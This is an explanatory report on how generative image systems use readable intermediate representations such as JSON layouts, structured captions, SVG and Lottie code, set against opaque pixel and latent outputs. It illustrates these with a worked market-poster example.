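# Human-readable intermediate representations and opaque outputs in generative AI: the trade-offs

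## What is a human-readable intermediate representation?

A human-readable intermediate representation is a description that people can read, which a generative AI system produces from a user's request and then uses to make the final output. For an image, it may be a list of regions with positions and sizes, a set of named fields, or a short program. Other systems go straight from the request to a picture, a sound file or a vector (a list of numbers) and keep no readable record of the choices behind it. The contrast is clearest in image generation, where several companies released models built around a written structure in 2025 and 2026, alongside models that work from prose alone.

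### One poster in five forms

Suppose a user types: "A poster for a street market, with the headline HARBOUR MARKET, a fruit stall and the date 12 June." The prompt specifies the wording and the subject, but before a picture exists, the system has to decide where the headline goes, how large the stall is and which fruit is on it.

A layout specifies part of an image in text, as a hierarchical list of regions, each with a position, a size and a description. The example below is in JSON, a plain-text format that stores data as named fields and nested lists. The four numbers in each box are the left edge, top edge, width and height, in pixels.

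```json
{"canvas": [1024, 1024], "regions": [
  {"id": "headline", "box": [112, 64, 800, 140],
   "text": "HARBOUR MARKET", "color": "dark green"},
  {"id": "stall", "box": [162, 270, 700, 520],
   "description": "wooden fruit stall, oranges in front",
   "regions": [
     {"id": "awning", "box": [162, 270, 700, 130],
      "description": "red and white stripes"}]},
  {"id": "date", "box": [362, 850, 300, 90],
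   "text": "12 June", "color": "red"}
]}
```

The poster can also take the form of a drawing program. SVG is a text format for shapes and lettering that any web browser can display, and a few lines of it might run:

```svg
<svg viewBox="0 0 1024 1024">
  <rect width="1024" height="1024" fill="ivory"/>
  <text x="512" y="170" font-size="88" text-anchor="middle"
        fill="darkgreen">HARBOUR MARKET</text>
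  <rect x="162" y="270" width="700" height="130" fill="crimson"/>
  <circle cx="420" cy="620" r="34" fill="orange"/>
  <text x="512" y="915" font-size="72" text-anchor="middle"
        fill="red">12 June</text>
</svg>
```

These lines are more exact than the layout, but they produce only a plain red awning and a single orange. A convincing stall would need many more shapes, because the browser draws only what the file contains. Turning the layout's phrase "wooden fruit stall" into an image requires a different kind of renderer, a model that has learned from pictures what such stalls look like.

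The poster as an image is a grid of 1024 by 1024 pixels, each with three colour values between 0 and 255, which makes 3,145,728 numbers in total. The first three are 255, 255 and 240, which make the corner pixel ivory. The layout takes about 450 characters.

The fifth form is a latent vector, a long list of numbers that encodes the image in a form people cannot read. Most current image models work on latents because they are smaller than pixel data. An encoder network compresses the image into a latent, and a decoder network turns the latent back into pixels. The Stable Diffusion 3 paper, *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), describes an encoder that shrinks height and width eightfold and stores 16 numbers, called channels, at each remaining position. For the poster, that makes 128 × 128 × 16 = 262,144 numbers, a twelfth as many as the red, green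 and blue values of its pixels. The image model FLUX also shrinks height and width eightfold, so each position corresponds to a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, as *Your Latent Mask is Wrong* (2025) explains.

Sixteen channels is a reasonable typical figure. *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID* (2026) lists the same latent shape for FLUX.1, Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3. But in *KVAE-3.0*, Kirillov, Parkhomenko and colleagues (2026) describe an increase from 4 channels in the original Stable Diffusion to 16 in FLUX.1 and 32 in FLUX.2. With 32 channels, the poster's latent would hold 524,288 numbers.

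### Where the term comes from

The term "intermediate representation" comes from compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions for a processor. LMU's course notes *Intermediate Representations* define it as any representation of a program "between" the source and target languages. Its main advantage is that it reduces the number of translators needed. If the representation depends on neither the source language nor the processor, supporting ten programming languages on five processors takes ten translators into it and five out of it, whereas direct translation would take fifty.

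A compiler's intermediate form does not have to be readable. The reference manual of LLVM, a compiler framework that serves many programming languages, lists three forms of the same code: a structure in memory, a compact binary file, and a human-readable assembly language. An early edition of the manual justifies the text form as a natural way to debug and visualise what the compiler does to a program.

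Reve (2026), a company that makes image models, applies the idea to images. It says a layout is to an image what HTML is to a web page or SVG is to a vector drawing. The comparison with compilers is useful but loose in two places. A compiler must preserve the meaning of its source, but the system that wrote the market layout had to add oranges, which the prompt never mentioned. The later stages of a compiler also carry out the intermediate code exactly, while a learned image renderer follows a layout only as well as its training allows.

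### How the models generate, and where a readable stage fits

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word from a vocabulary of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 entries. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes how each token is chosen. The network compresses everything written so far into a single vector h of about 1,000 to 10,000 numbers. Every token v in the vocabulary has a vector u(v) of the same length, and its score is the inner product h · u(v). The model turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials for all tokens. The system then picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats the process. In the poster's layout, for example, the token for MARKET would score high after `"text": "HARBOUR`.

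A language model produces text, so people can inspect anything it writes, including a layout or an SVG file. But a high-probability output is a typical one, as Aboulalaâ stresses, and the training objective does not measure whether a statement is correct. When the user leaves a detail open, the model tends to supply a common one.

A diffusion model makes images by removing noise. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe a forward process that gradually turns data into noise and a learned process that runs the other way, refining coarse structure into fine detail. In one common version, training mixes the latent z of a real image with random noise ε in a proportion t:

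z(t) = (1 − t) · z + t · ε

The model learns to predict ε − z, the direction from image to noise, given only the mixture. To generate an image, the system starts with pure noise at t = 1 and takes small steps in the opposite direction until t = 0. The decoder then produces the pixels. Kirillov and colleagues used 50 steps in their image tests.

The prompt steers every step. Stable Diffusion 3 receives it mainly as 154 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, which frozen text models compute from the words. An additional term called guidance can push each step further towards the request. Halfway through, the poster exists only as a noisy latent, which has no field for the headline's position.

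The convenient place for a readable stage is therefore before diffusion starts. Many systems already have a weak version of this stage. According to Reve, a language model expands the user's prompt into a long prose description, which a diffusion model then renders. Reve objects that prose is ambiguous and that a small change to it can alter the whole image. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (Chen, Deng and colleagues at ByteDance, 2026) replaces the prose with a structured prompt, which describes the image as named fields in JSON. Some fields cover the whole scene, such as lighting and style. Others give each object's attributes and bounding box, or record relations between objects. In the simplest pipeline, one call to a language model, the prompter, turns the request into a structured prompt, and one call to the diffusion model turns that prompt into an image.

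The renderer has to learn this format from examples. Captions from the web are too short and noisy for this. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) reports that developers now routinely use models that read images to write dense, structured captions for the training data. Reve builds layout models, which use a hierarchical layout as the intermediate representation. An SVG pipeline needs no diffusion, since a language model writes the file and a fixed program draws it.

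### Two senses of "opaque"

A finished file is opaque when it carries no readable record of the decisions behind it. A flat image of the market poster is opaque even though anyone can look up the value of every pixel, because nothing in the file marks the headline as lettering or the awning as part of the stall. A user who wants to move the date has to repaint the area or generate it again. Keeping the layout with the image largely solves this problem, and Reve's current API returns a layout with the image when it creates or edits one.

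An internal state is opaque when nobody can read it even with full access. The poster's latent and the language model's vector h are both examples. A layout does not make either of them readable. It gives the position of the oranges but does not explain why the model wrote oranges rather than plums. Similarly, every coordinate in an SVG file can be legible even though the computation that produced crimson consists of operations on vectors nobody can read.

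Promotional writing tends to conflate the readable representation with the vectors inside the model. When Reve launched an earlier version of its product, it contrasted "hiding the model's understanding behind a black box" with its own practice of exposing the internal representation. Reve exposes the layout, which is a real improvement on a flat file because users can see and move the parts of their picture. But the layout isn't evidence about the vectors, and calling it the model's "understanding" assumes that the two match, which would have to be tested.

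### Legible, editable, causally relevant, complete

A representation is legible if a person can read it and correctly tell what it describes. It is editable if a person or a program can change it and give the changed version back to the system. It is causally relevant if changing it changes the output accordingly, and complete if it specifies everything about the output that matters. People discussing transparency often assume that a representation with one of these properties also has the others.

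Reve's interface shows the difference between being able to read an intermediate representation and being able to edit it. Its older call for creating an image accepts a prompt of up to 2,560 characters, which the documentation says the model will automatically enhance. The documented response contains the picture, a version number and billing data, but no field for the enhanced prompt, so the caller can't see it. The newer version returns the layout, which makes it readable, and a separate call renders an image from a layout the caller supplies, which makes it editable. A service could easily return the layout without accepting an edited one.

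Even a legible, editable text may have little effect on the image. Gutflaish, Kachlon and colleagues (2025), who built the image model FIBO at Bria, trace this problem to training data in *Generating an Image From 1,000 Words*. Captions usually omit some of what is in the picture, so a model trained on them has to fill the gaps, and it often learns to ignore instructions as well. A user could change "oranges" to "plums" in a clear field and get oranges again. Only tests of causal relevance, which alter the text and compare the outputs, can rule this out. By contrast, no person can read the numbers in the latent, but a program can edit the image by changing them. Their positions line up with patches of the image, so overwriting the numbers that cover the stall changes that part of the poster.

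Completeness is the hardest of the four to reach. Chen and colleagues point out that visual content missing from a caption never reaches the model as a training signal. A schema, the fixed set of fields that a structured description may or must contain, also limits what can be recorded. The instructions for writing FIBO's captions allow at most five entries for lettering, so a poster with a headline, a date and six price cards would have three pieces of text without an entry. The same schema records location in phrases such as "top-left", which leave more of the placement to the renderer than a bounding box does. Even the SVG above doesn't specify a typeface, so two browsers may render the headline differently.

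Reve published a rough measure of how much of an image a layout leaves out. It rebuilt images from layouts alone and scored their likeness to the originals with CLIP, a model that compares the content of images. An identical image would score 1. The score rose from 0.865 with no regions to 0.905 with ten and 0.929 with fifty, and the last ten regions added only 0.002. CLIP is poor at comparing small details, and Reve sells the method, but the scores indicate that fifty regions still leave part of the picture undescribed.

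Longer descriptions narrow that gap but are harder to read. FIBO's structured captions average 1,160 tokens, compared with a few hundred characters for the market poster. Gutflaish and colleagues say that users cannot be expected to write such captions.

### The claims in dispute

The argument for transparency is that a readable representation lets people see what a system is about to make and correct it, instead of receiving only the result. The argument for cooperation is that several participants can work from a shared structure. Reve describes this in terms of agents (AI models that take actions over many steps, using tools and other programs), which could work with each other and their users inside the same image instead of passing finished pictures around. The counterargument to both is that structures detailed enough to control the output are so long and complex that people need further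 tools to interpret them.

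## How does an image model work from a written layout?

An image model that works from a written layout first writes the layout, then draws the image from it. Researchers were already generating images in 2018 from scene graphs, which list the objects in a scene and link them with relations such as "left of". By 2023 language models were laying out boxes for diffusion models to fill. Chen and colleagues mention two systems related to their own. GLIGEN (2023) gives an existing diffusion model positions as an additional input, and RPG (2024) uses a language model to split the prompt into a sub-prompt for each region.

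GLIGEN and RPG start from an image model trained on ordinary captions. The systems from Reve, Bria and ByteDance instead train the renderer on structured descriptions. Reve first described its layouts in 2025, released Reve 2.0 in June 2026 and opened the layout model to outside programmers in July. Bria published FIBO in November 2025, and ByteDance published its structured prompts in July 2026.

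In Reve's system, one model writes the layout and renders the image. It accepts any mix of instructions, images and existing layouts, works through the request in an internal thinking trace (text that a model generates before its answer), derives a layout from the trace, and renders the pixels. Bria and ByteDance divide the work between two models. In Bria's FIBO, a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, expands the request into a JSON caption of about a thousand words, and an image model with 8 billion parameters generates the image from that caption. ByteDance's prompter writes a structured prompt, which a version of the diffusion model Qwen-Image renders.

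### Reve's case against prose

Reve considers prose too ambiguous for control and says that a user who asks in plain text for a specific colour or position is "out of luck". When Reve introduced layouts in 2025, it also said that describing the exact positions, shapes and colour gradients of even a simple photograph would take thousands of words and still be imprecise.

Reve is right that coordinates specify position more precisely than prose, since the box [112, 64, 800, 140] describes one placement and "near the top" describes many. But Reve overstates how badly prose does. On GenEval, a benchmark of short prompts on which a perfect score is 1, Gutflaish and colleagues report that Qwen-Image, working from prose, scored 0.87 for colours and 0.77 for position. FLUX.1-dev scored only 0.19 for position, so how well prose works depends a good deal on the model.

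A layout also contains prose. The stall's description, "wooden fruit stall, oranges in front", doesn't specify the number of oranges or the angle of view. The layout confines that ambiguity to a box 700 pixels wide and 520 high, but the renderer still has to fill in the missing details.

Chen and colleagues provide some support from outside the company. They described one image in prose at four lengths, all from the same annotation. The longer descriptions did not help their model reconstruct the image, but additional structured fields did. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format, because those fields also added information.

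### What the description contains

An element of a Reve layout has a position, size and description, and may also have a colour or a reference image. For example, a user can attach a photograph of the real stall to its region. This is more exact than any wording, but it means that a layout may not be entirely text. Reve's launch posts don't list every field, so it is unclear whether lighting or camera settings have their own.

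Bria has published FIBO's whole schema. It has ten top-level fields: a short description, the objects, the background, lighting, aesthetics (composition, colour scheme and mood), camera characteristics, the medium, the artistic style, the context and the lettering. An entry for the market stall might look like this:

```json
{"description": "A wooden market stall with crates of fruit",
 "location": "center",
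 "relative_size": "large within frame",
 "shape_and_color": "rectangular, brown, striped awning",
 "texture": "rough",
 "appearance_details": "oranges piled at the front",
 "relationship": "below the headline and above the date",
 "orientation": "upright",
 "number_of_objects": null,
 "pose": null, "expression": null, "clothing": null,
 "action": null, "gender": null,
 "skin_tone_and_texture": null}
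```

The schema requires all fifteen fields for every object, although ten may be null. Even a stall therefore has six empty fields for describing people. Gutflaish and colleagues require every field because they think incomplete captions lead models to guess. The instructions allow at most five objects, and any others go in the background field. A crowd of market shoppers would need to share an entry with a number in `number_of_objects`, or be mentioned in the background.

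Besides the lighting, style, attributes and boxes mentioned earlier, ByteDance's structured prompt has global fields for the picture's intent, atmosphere and photography. The entry for each foreground element also covers its actions, its own photography and, optionally, its depth (distance from the camera). A relationship field might record that the oranges rest on the stall.

### How the training images get their descriptions

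Training a renderer on such descriptions takes a very large set of annotated pictures, and the three companies annotated theirs in different ways.

Reve started from dense human annotations and built a data pipeline that covers billions of images. Reve does not say how many images people annotated or how well the automatic layouts agree with the human annotations.

Bria trained its model on 120 million licensed images, and Google's Gemini 2.5 wrote the captions. A setting called structured outputs forced each caption to fit the schema. Gemini's instructions limit an object's description to 100 words and define a person's left and right from that person's point of view, so their left arm may appear on the right of the picture. Gutflaish and colleagues found that vision-language models describe visible facts well but tend to overrate image quality, so the team added scores from two other models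 that predict how attractive people find an image. People make up 39% of the training images and typography 10%, so posters are a minority.

ByteDance did not trust a single model with the whole annotation. A general vision-language model is less reliable on precise geometry and on which side of a body is which, and an error of this kind would enter the caption as if it were a fact. Chen and colleagues therefore used several models in sequence:

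1. A vision-language model reads the whole image, fills in the global fields and lists the elements with identifiers and boxes.
2. The same kind of model examines a crop of each element. For people, a pose model called Sapiens first locates 133 points on the body and draws them over the crop.
3. Depth Anything V2 estimates how far away each element is, and SAM 2.1 traces its outline, which shows what overlaps what.
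4. A vision-language model reconciles this evidence and writes the full structured prompt.
5. A program deletes groups of fields to produce shorter versions of the same record.

The shorter versions show how much text each kind of information takes up.

| Level | Fields added | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| L5 | Base fields | 447 |
| L6 | Bounding boxes | 542 |
| L7 | Scene context | 647 |
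| L8 | Dynamic attributes | 803 |
| L9 | Depth and relationships | 1,062 |
| L10 | Photography of each element | 1,374 |

The boxes, which fix where everything goes, cost only 95 tokens. Depth and relationships cost 259, and the photographic details another 312.

### From nineteen words to a full description

The request for the market poster is nineteen words long, so the prompter has to guess most of what goes into a thousand-word description of the poster. The user can catch wrong guesses by reading the description.

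Reve built its model by further training open-weight Qwen language models in spatial reasoning with layouts. Bria's vision-language model works in three modes. In generate mode, it expands a short prompt into the JSON caption. In refine mode, it revises an existing caption according to an instruction such as "backlit". In inspire mode, it writes a caption from a picture the user supplies, with or without an instruction. The code that Bria AI (2026) publishes with the model passes only this caption to the renderer, so anything in the picture that the caption omits is lost. Gemini 2.5 can serve as the vision-language model but is expensive, so Bria also trained a small open model for the task.

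Chen and colleagues found that even a ready-made Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters wrote JSON that was valid but had too little visual detail, and the images often looked too simple. They therefore trained their own prompter in three stages.

In the first stage, the prompter trains on pairs of texts about the same image. One is the image's original caption, which stands in for a user's request, and the other is the structured prompt from the annotation pipeline. Many layouts can fit the same caption, so the prompter learns what a plausible completion looks like, including where objects tend to go.

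The second stage trains the prompter to reason before it writes. A vision-language model with access to the image writes out reasoning that could lead a prompter without the image to the structured prompt. Because this model already has the answer, its reasoning can include details that nothing in the request suggests. A Gemini model rejects such examples. For the poster, it might accept a striped awning because market stalls often have one, but reject a particular scratch on the wood.

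In the third stage the prompter practises on its own. It writes its reasoning and a structured prompt, the diffusion model renders the prompt, and a verifier compares the picture with the request. The verifier sometimes accepts bad pictures and rejects good ones, so Chen and colleagues set a strict threshold and use its score only to decide which attempts to keep. The lesson itself comes from a teacher model that sees the original image. For each attempt kept, training reduces

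loss = (1/T) · Σ D( p(next token | text so far, request, image), q(next token | text so far, request) )

Here p is the teacher's probability distribution, q is the prompter's, and the sum runs over the T tokens of the attempt. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and increases as they differ more. The prompter is given only the request, but it gradually learns to make choices like those of a model that was given a suitable picture.

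### How FIBO takes in a long caption without adding tokens

The renderer must then connect the words to parts of the picture. FIBO's image model is a transformer, a stack of blocks that process the caption and image as lists of tokens, each a vector of D numbers. In every block, attention compares every token with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the number of tokens. A 1,160-token caption therefore requires a lot of computation, especially early in training. Bria ran 652,000 of its roughly 800,000 pretraining steps on images of 256 by 256 pixels, which produce far fewer tokens than the captions do.

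Bria wanted to give its image model more information from SmolLM3-3B, the small language model that reads the caption. SmolLM3-3B's layers capture different aspects of the language, so the image model benefits from receiving the outputs of many layers, not just the last. Gutflaish and colleagues introduced DimFusion, which combines these outputs along the length of the vectors. The obvious alternative, appending each layer's output to the caption as additional tokens, doubles the number of text tokens in every block.

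FIBO has 24 attention heads of 128 numbers each, which gives D = 3,072. Call the number of caption tokens n and the length of the language model's vectors d. DimFusion then works as follows:

1. For each caption token, join the outputs of the language model's last two layers end to end. The result has n rows of 2d numbers.
2. Multiply by a learned matrix that shortens each row to D/2 = 1,536 numbers. This is the text encoding.
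3. At each block, take the output of the corresponding language-model layer (n rows of d numbers) and shorten it to 1,536 numbers in the same way.
4. Attach it to the text encoding. Each row now has 1,536 + 1,536 = 3,072 numbers, the same as an image token.
5. Run the block, in which text and image tokens exchange information through attention.
6. Discard the attached half of each text token. Keep the other half, which the block has updated, and return to step 3 with the next block.

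The number of text tokens stays at n throughout. The half that remains carries information from block to block, while the other half brings in a new layer each time.

If a low-resolution image takes 256 tokens and its caption takes 1,160, attention compares 1,416 tokens with one another, or about 2.0 million pairs. Appending a layer as another 1,160 tokens would raise the total to 2,576 tokens and about 6.6 million pairs.

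Attention is only part of the computation, so the measured saving was smaller. In a test with image models of 1 billion parameters, a training step took 0.5 seconds with DimFusion and 0.8 seconds with appended tokens. Image quality was about the same. FID, which measures how much a set of generated images differs statistically from real ones (lower is better), was 15.58 with DimFusion and 15.90 with appended tokens. A model that used only the final layer of an older text encoder, T5-XXL, scored 36.46. Its worse score reflects both the different language model and the use of fewer layers.

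### The poster from request to second version

In the market example, the prompter answers the request with the layout from the start of the report. The renderer draws the first version of the poster from that layout, with the headline at the top, oranges on the stall and the date at the bottom.

The user now wants the date directly under the headline, and plums instead of oranges. The date's box is 90 pixels high, but the headline ends at 204 and the stall begins at 270, which leaves only 66. The stall has to move down by 60 pixels, and because this layout measures every box from the corner of the canvas, the awning's box has to change with it:

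```diff
  {"id": "stall",
-  "box": [162, 270, 700, 520],
+  "box": [162, 330, 700, 520],
-  "description": "wooden fruit stall, oranges in front",
+  "description": "wooden fruit stall, plums in front",
   "regions": [
     {"id": "awning",
-     "box": [162, 270, 700, 130],
+     "box": [162, 330, 700, 130],
      "description": "red and white stripes"}]},
  {"id": "date",
-  "box": [362, 850, 300, 90],
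+  "box": [362, 220, 300, 90],
   "text": "12 June", "color": "red"}
```

The two requests required four changes to the layout. Few users would want to work out these numbers by hand, and none of the three systems requires them to.

In Reve's editor, the user selects an object in the picture and its controls appear. The 2025 version already let people move, resize, add, remove and replace objects by hand. Programmers can also render one layout several times to get variations. At the launch of version 2.0, Reve promised that the rest of the scene "adjusts around your edit", which conflicts with its later promise of changes to one part of an image "without touching the rest of it". Users could reasonably want either, because a new background should change the light on the stall but a new date shouldn't. The layout has no obvious place for the user to choose between them.

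With FIBO, the user can type "put the date under the headline and use plums". The vision-language model then rewrites the caption, changing the date's location from something like "bottom-center" to "top-center, below the headline". Bria AI returns the caption as an ordinary JSON file along with the image, so the user can also change a word in a text editor. FIBO's locations are phrases, so the user cannot set the date exactly 16 pixels below the headline.

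ByteDance's system allows direct edits to the fields, and moving an object replaces its bounding box. The system can also revise its own output, with a judge examining the rendered picture and the prompter rewriting the fields that caused any errors. Chen and colleagues say an edit preserves "much of the remaining composition", a more modest claim than Reve's.

FIBO re-renders an edited picture rather than retouching it. It draws the second version from the new caption and the same seed, the number that determines the starting noise, without receiving the first picture. In the diffusion formula given earlier, ε is therefore identical, but the new caption alters the model's prediction at every step and potentially at every position in the latent. Nothing in the arithmetic restricts the change to the date and the fruit. If the awning keeps its stripes, it is because the model learned in training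 to tie each part of the caption to its own part of the picture. Gutflaish and colleagues report that unedited details usually stay the same, with examples such as a black mug turned white, although they never trained FIBO on before-and-after pairs. Reve's model can take the existing image as input together with the edited layout, so it can copy from the first poster.

Each new version requires another full rendering. The original FIBO runs its network 100 times per image, with two passes in each of 50 steps because of guidance. Bria AI released a faster version in August 2026 that needs only four to six passes, which makes repeated editing more practical.

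### Plans that stay inside the system

A system can plan a composition without giving the user the plan. The design platform company Canva released its first public image model, Craft, in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Canva Launches Craft Image Model That Plans Layouts Before Rendering* (2026), Craft first determines how the elements of a composition relate visually and where the text goes, and then generates the image. Canva trained it on millions of human-made templates from its library, including posters, menus and presentations. Hale (2026), in *Canva launches Craft* for the technology site TechRadar, also describes a model trained on human-designed templates.

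Craft thus does the same two jobs as Reve's model, but the launch coverage doesn't describe a way to read the plan, edit it or send it back. It also doesn't specify whether the plan is text or something else, such as a set of vectors. Canva says the design allows more targeted changes to individual elements, and it plans to add more advanced editing features.

EconoTimes reports that, for now, a user who wants separate parts can run the finished image through Magic Layers, a Canva tool that converts pictures into editable elements. If that tool works from the pixels alone, it has to detect where the headline and the stall are, even though Craft set their positions before drawing them.

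## How do models produce editable code instead of pixels?

A language model can also produce a picture as a code artefact, which is source code that another program renders. The SVG version of the market poster is an example. The headline and the awning remain separate elements in the SVG file, and a given browser draws that file the same way every time.

Besides SVG, models write CAD (computer-aided design) programs, which describe mechanical parts, and code for Blender, a free program for building and rendering 3D scenes.

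| Code artefact | What the source specifies | Renderer |
|---|---|---|
| SVG | Shapes, curves, lettering, colours | Web browser or drawing program |
| HTML with CSS | Text, images and rules for arranging them | Web browser |
| Lottie | Vector shapes, layers and the timing of their motion, in JSON | Lottie player |
| CAD program | Dimensions and the operations that build a part | Geometry kernel |
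| Blender script | Objects, materials, lights and cameras | Blender |

### From a visible error to a line of source

Li (2026), in *The Next Frontier of Visual AI Is Code*, makes an investor's case for this route on the website of the venture capital firm a16z. Li describes a loop in which the model writes the code, renders it, inspects the result and revises the source. With the market poster, the loop might run like this:

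1. The model writes the SVG file and sets the headline at `font-size="120"`.
2. A browser renders the file. In a common serif typeface, HARBOUR MARKET is about 9.4 times as wide as its font size, so the headline comes out at roughly 1,120 pixels on a canvas of 1,024.
3. The model examines a screenshot, in which the first and last letters run off the edges.
4. The model reduces the font size to 88, which brings the headline down to about 820 pixels, and renders the file again.

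```diff
- <text x="512" y="170" font-size="120" text-anchor="middle"
+ <text x="512" y="170" font-size="88" text-anchor="middle"
        fill="darkgreen">HARBOUR MARKET</text>
```

The file doesn't specify the headline's width, which depends on the letter shapes in the typeface, so the model has to render the poster to be sure of catching the error. The faulty line is then easy to find because it is the only one containing the words HARBOUR MARKET. After that line is edited, the browser draws everything else exactly as before. In FIBO, by contrast, a new caption can affect every position in the latent.

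Li argues that feedback on a generated image can show that one attempt is better than another, but not what to edit. In code, bad spacing can be traced to a CSS rule and a slow animation to a timing value. This is a fair description of SVG with fixed coordinates. In an ordinary web page, however, an element's position depends on the elements before it, so a date may sit too low because the headline above it is too large.

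CAD programs have the same difficulty, because later operations build on earlier ones. In *Advances in Agentic Computer Graphics*, Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) suggest that this is one reason CAD systems more often rewrite the whole program, while systems for 3D scenes more often patch one part. Their survey covers 350 papers published between 2024 and September 2026. Over that period, the share of systems that make local patches rose from 50% to 83%.

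Of the 304 works that use observations as feedback, 77% use visual ones, and 58% combine several kinds, such as screenshots, error messages and data about the scene. These percentages are approximate because an AI system assigned the labels, and automatic checks didn't test whether the labels were correct.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the loop with LL3M, a system that writes Blender programs. In one example, it modelled a fire hydrant without its cap. The first revision added the cap but left it floating above the hydrant. The system caught this new error only because it rendered the scene again, and a second revision lowered the cap into place.

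### A poster the model could not see

*Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models* (Willison, 2026) describes a case where the model couldn't inspect its own work. In November 2026, the software developer Simon Willison asked Google's Gemini 4 Neon for a 1970s-style SVG poster about the recovery of the kākāpō, a flightless New Zealand parrot. He used AI Studio, Google's web tool for trying its models, which doesn't render SVG.

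The model put text in a pill-shaped label that was too small for it. This is the same kind of error as the oversized headline, since the file gives the label's width but not the text's. Willison had to send a picture of the fault and ask for a correction, then send two more pictures of other faults. He also asked for a more realistic bird, especially the face.

Willison was pleased with the finished poster. The model had searched the web for its statistics, and Willison checked them and found them all correct. Anyone can change the wording directly in the SVG file or open the file in a drawing program such as Inkscape. Willison notes that a model with access to a coding environment can produce HTML, Blender scripts and many other formats in the same way.

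Willison still prefers dedicated image models for photorealistic pictures but favours code for diagrams, posters, interface components and game assets. Image models can leave odd glitches in the details, and they draw the shapes of letters directly instead of using a font. Their output is also flat, so a user can describe a change or mark it on the picture but can't select and move a single element.

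This example covers only one poster, which was judged by the person who commissioned it and inspected by a person rather than the model. It does show that rendering would have exposed the faults and that the model could fix them in the source once they were pointed out. Li says that each retry with an image model often produces a new output, but Willison says that recent ones can edit a picture over several turns while preserving its details. If so, both kinds of model can now revise their work, and code's main advantage is direct control over each element.

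### Six ways to represent a scene

An agent that edits a poster's SVG file and looks at a screenshot of it uses two representations of the same poster. Liu and colleagues distinguish six forms of representation, which overlap and often exist side by side in one system. A 3D model of the market stall could take any of the six.

| Form | What it records | The market stall in this form |
|---|---|---|
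| Code | Operations, parameters and dependencies | A script that builds one crate and repeats it six times |
| Geometry | Explicit shapes and how their surfaces connect | The faces and edges of every plank |
| Scene structure and layouts | Objects, positions, hierarchy and relations | Six crates on a table, under an awning |
| Dynamic state | Values that change during a simulation | The position and speed of an orange rolling off the table |
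| Pixels | Appearance from one viewpoint | A picture of the stall from the front |
| Learned state | Appearance as a model encodes it | A latent vector for the stall |

Each form makes some changes easy but leaves out some information. In the script, one parameter can set the height of all six crates. A geometry file may contain the same crates as separate shapes, with no record that they were meant to match. Scene structure makes it easy to move a crate, but the geometry defines the crate's exact shape. Pixels show whether the stall looks right from the front, but not from the back. Learned state can reproduce the stall's appearance without marking where the table ends and a crate begins.

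The layouts from Reve and ByteDance are a form of scene structure. A Blender script produces geometry, which another program can measure. Liu and colleagues recommend identifying the form an agent edits separately from the form it receives as feedback. An agent with readable source code may still miss an error because it checks only a picture from one side.

### Readable for people, awkward for models

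A format that people can read may be a poor one for a model to write. Much of a Lottie file consists of brackets, field names and settings that hardly vary from one animation to the next, so a model trained on such files spends much of its effort reproducing these repeated parts. *OmniLottie* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to write a compact sequence of commands, which a program converts back into ordinary Lottie JSON.

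The conversion first strips out the repeated structure and turns each layer into commands with parameters. A command for a point on a curve, for example, needs six numbers: the point's position and the positions of the two handles that bend the curve. Each number x then becomes a single token:

token = ⌊x · s⌋ + o

The scale s sets how many decimal places are kept, and the brackets mean rounding down. The offset o gives each type of number its own range of tokens, so a position can't be confused with a duration. For example, with s = 10 and o = 200,000, a position of 53.2 becomes token 200,532, and the decoder recovers it as (200,532 − 200,000) / 10. Wording and font names stay as ordinary text tokens.

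The supplement to *OmniLottie* (2026) reports that the average animation shrinks from 2,562 tokens of raw JSON to 486. It describes the conversion to tokens and back as lossless, but the chosen scale limits the precision. At the scale used in the illustration, a position of 53.27 would come back as 53.2. Designers are unlikely to notice a difference that small.

To test whether the encoding mattered, Yang and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen2.5-VL, on each form. It produced a working animation for 13.4% of text prompts with raw JSON and 97.3% with the commands. The gap was about as wide for requests that included an image (15.9% against 92.0%) or consisted of a video (10.2% against 90.7%). In the main comparison with other systems, the model trained on commands had a lower success rate on text prompts, at 88.3% for descriptions of real animations and 82.1% for synthetic ones. Animations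 that work may still be mediocre, and an AI judge gave this model 5.63 out of 10 for matching the requested motion and 4.31 for matching the objects.

Because the result is ordinary JSON again, a person can trace many of the remaining failures to a specific field. In about 65% of the remaining failures, the animation has layers that render blank. Some of these animations contain a shape with no fill or outline. Others set the opacity to 1 on a scale that runs to 100, or start a layer at time 100 in an animation that ends at 60. In the other 35%, the list of layers is empty.

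Larger models have since become better at writing the raw format. In *Graphic-Design-Bench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote valid Lottie for all 50 text prompts, but for only 66% of prompts that also included an image. Three leading models wrote valid SVG 98% to 100% of the time. *Graphic-Design-Bench* still rates Lottie generation as unsolved, because the structure of the animations often differs from the reference. A compact encoding may therefore no longer be necessary for a large model to write a valid file, but it still saves tokens. It also causes people little trouble, since a program can translate between the two forms, much as LLVM does with its binary and text versions of the same code.

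### Code for the layers, an image model for the pictures

Code is a laborious way to draw a convincing fruit stall. In *Editable Visual Design*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) add that coding models tend to produce the same template, with a big headline, cards and rounded shadows. Their system divides the work between OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, and the image model GPT Image 2:

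1. The agent reads the brief and has the image model paint what the finished design could look like. A user who dislikes the direction can say so before any code exists.
2. The agent takes the colours, composition and style from this picture, but none of its pixels.
3. The image model generates each background and subject separately. A subject comes either with transparency or on flat green, which a script removes. The second method works only if the subject contains no green, which would rule out Willison's parrot.
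4. The agent writes the page in HTML and CSS at a fixed size, with real text, and tags every element that a user might want to move as a layer.
5. A program checks the page for overflowing elements, missing files and malformed structure. A vision-language model then reviews a screenshot, and the agent patches the faults, usually in one or two rounds.

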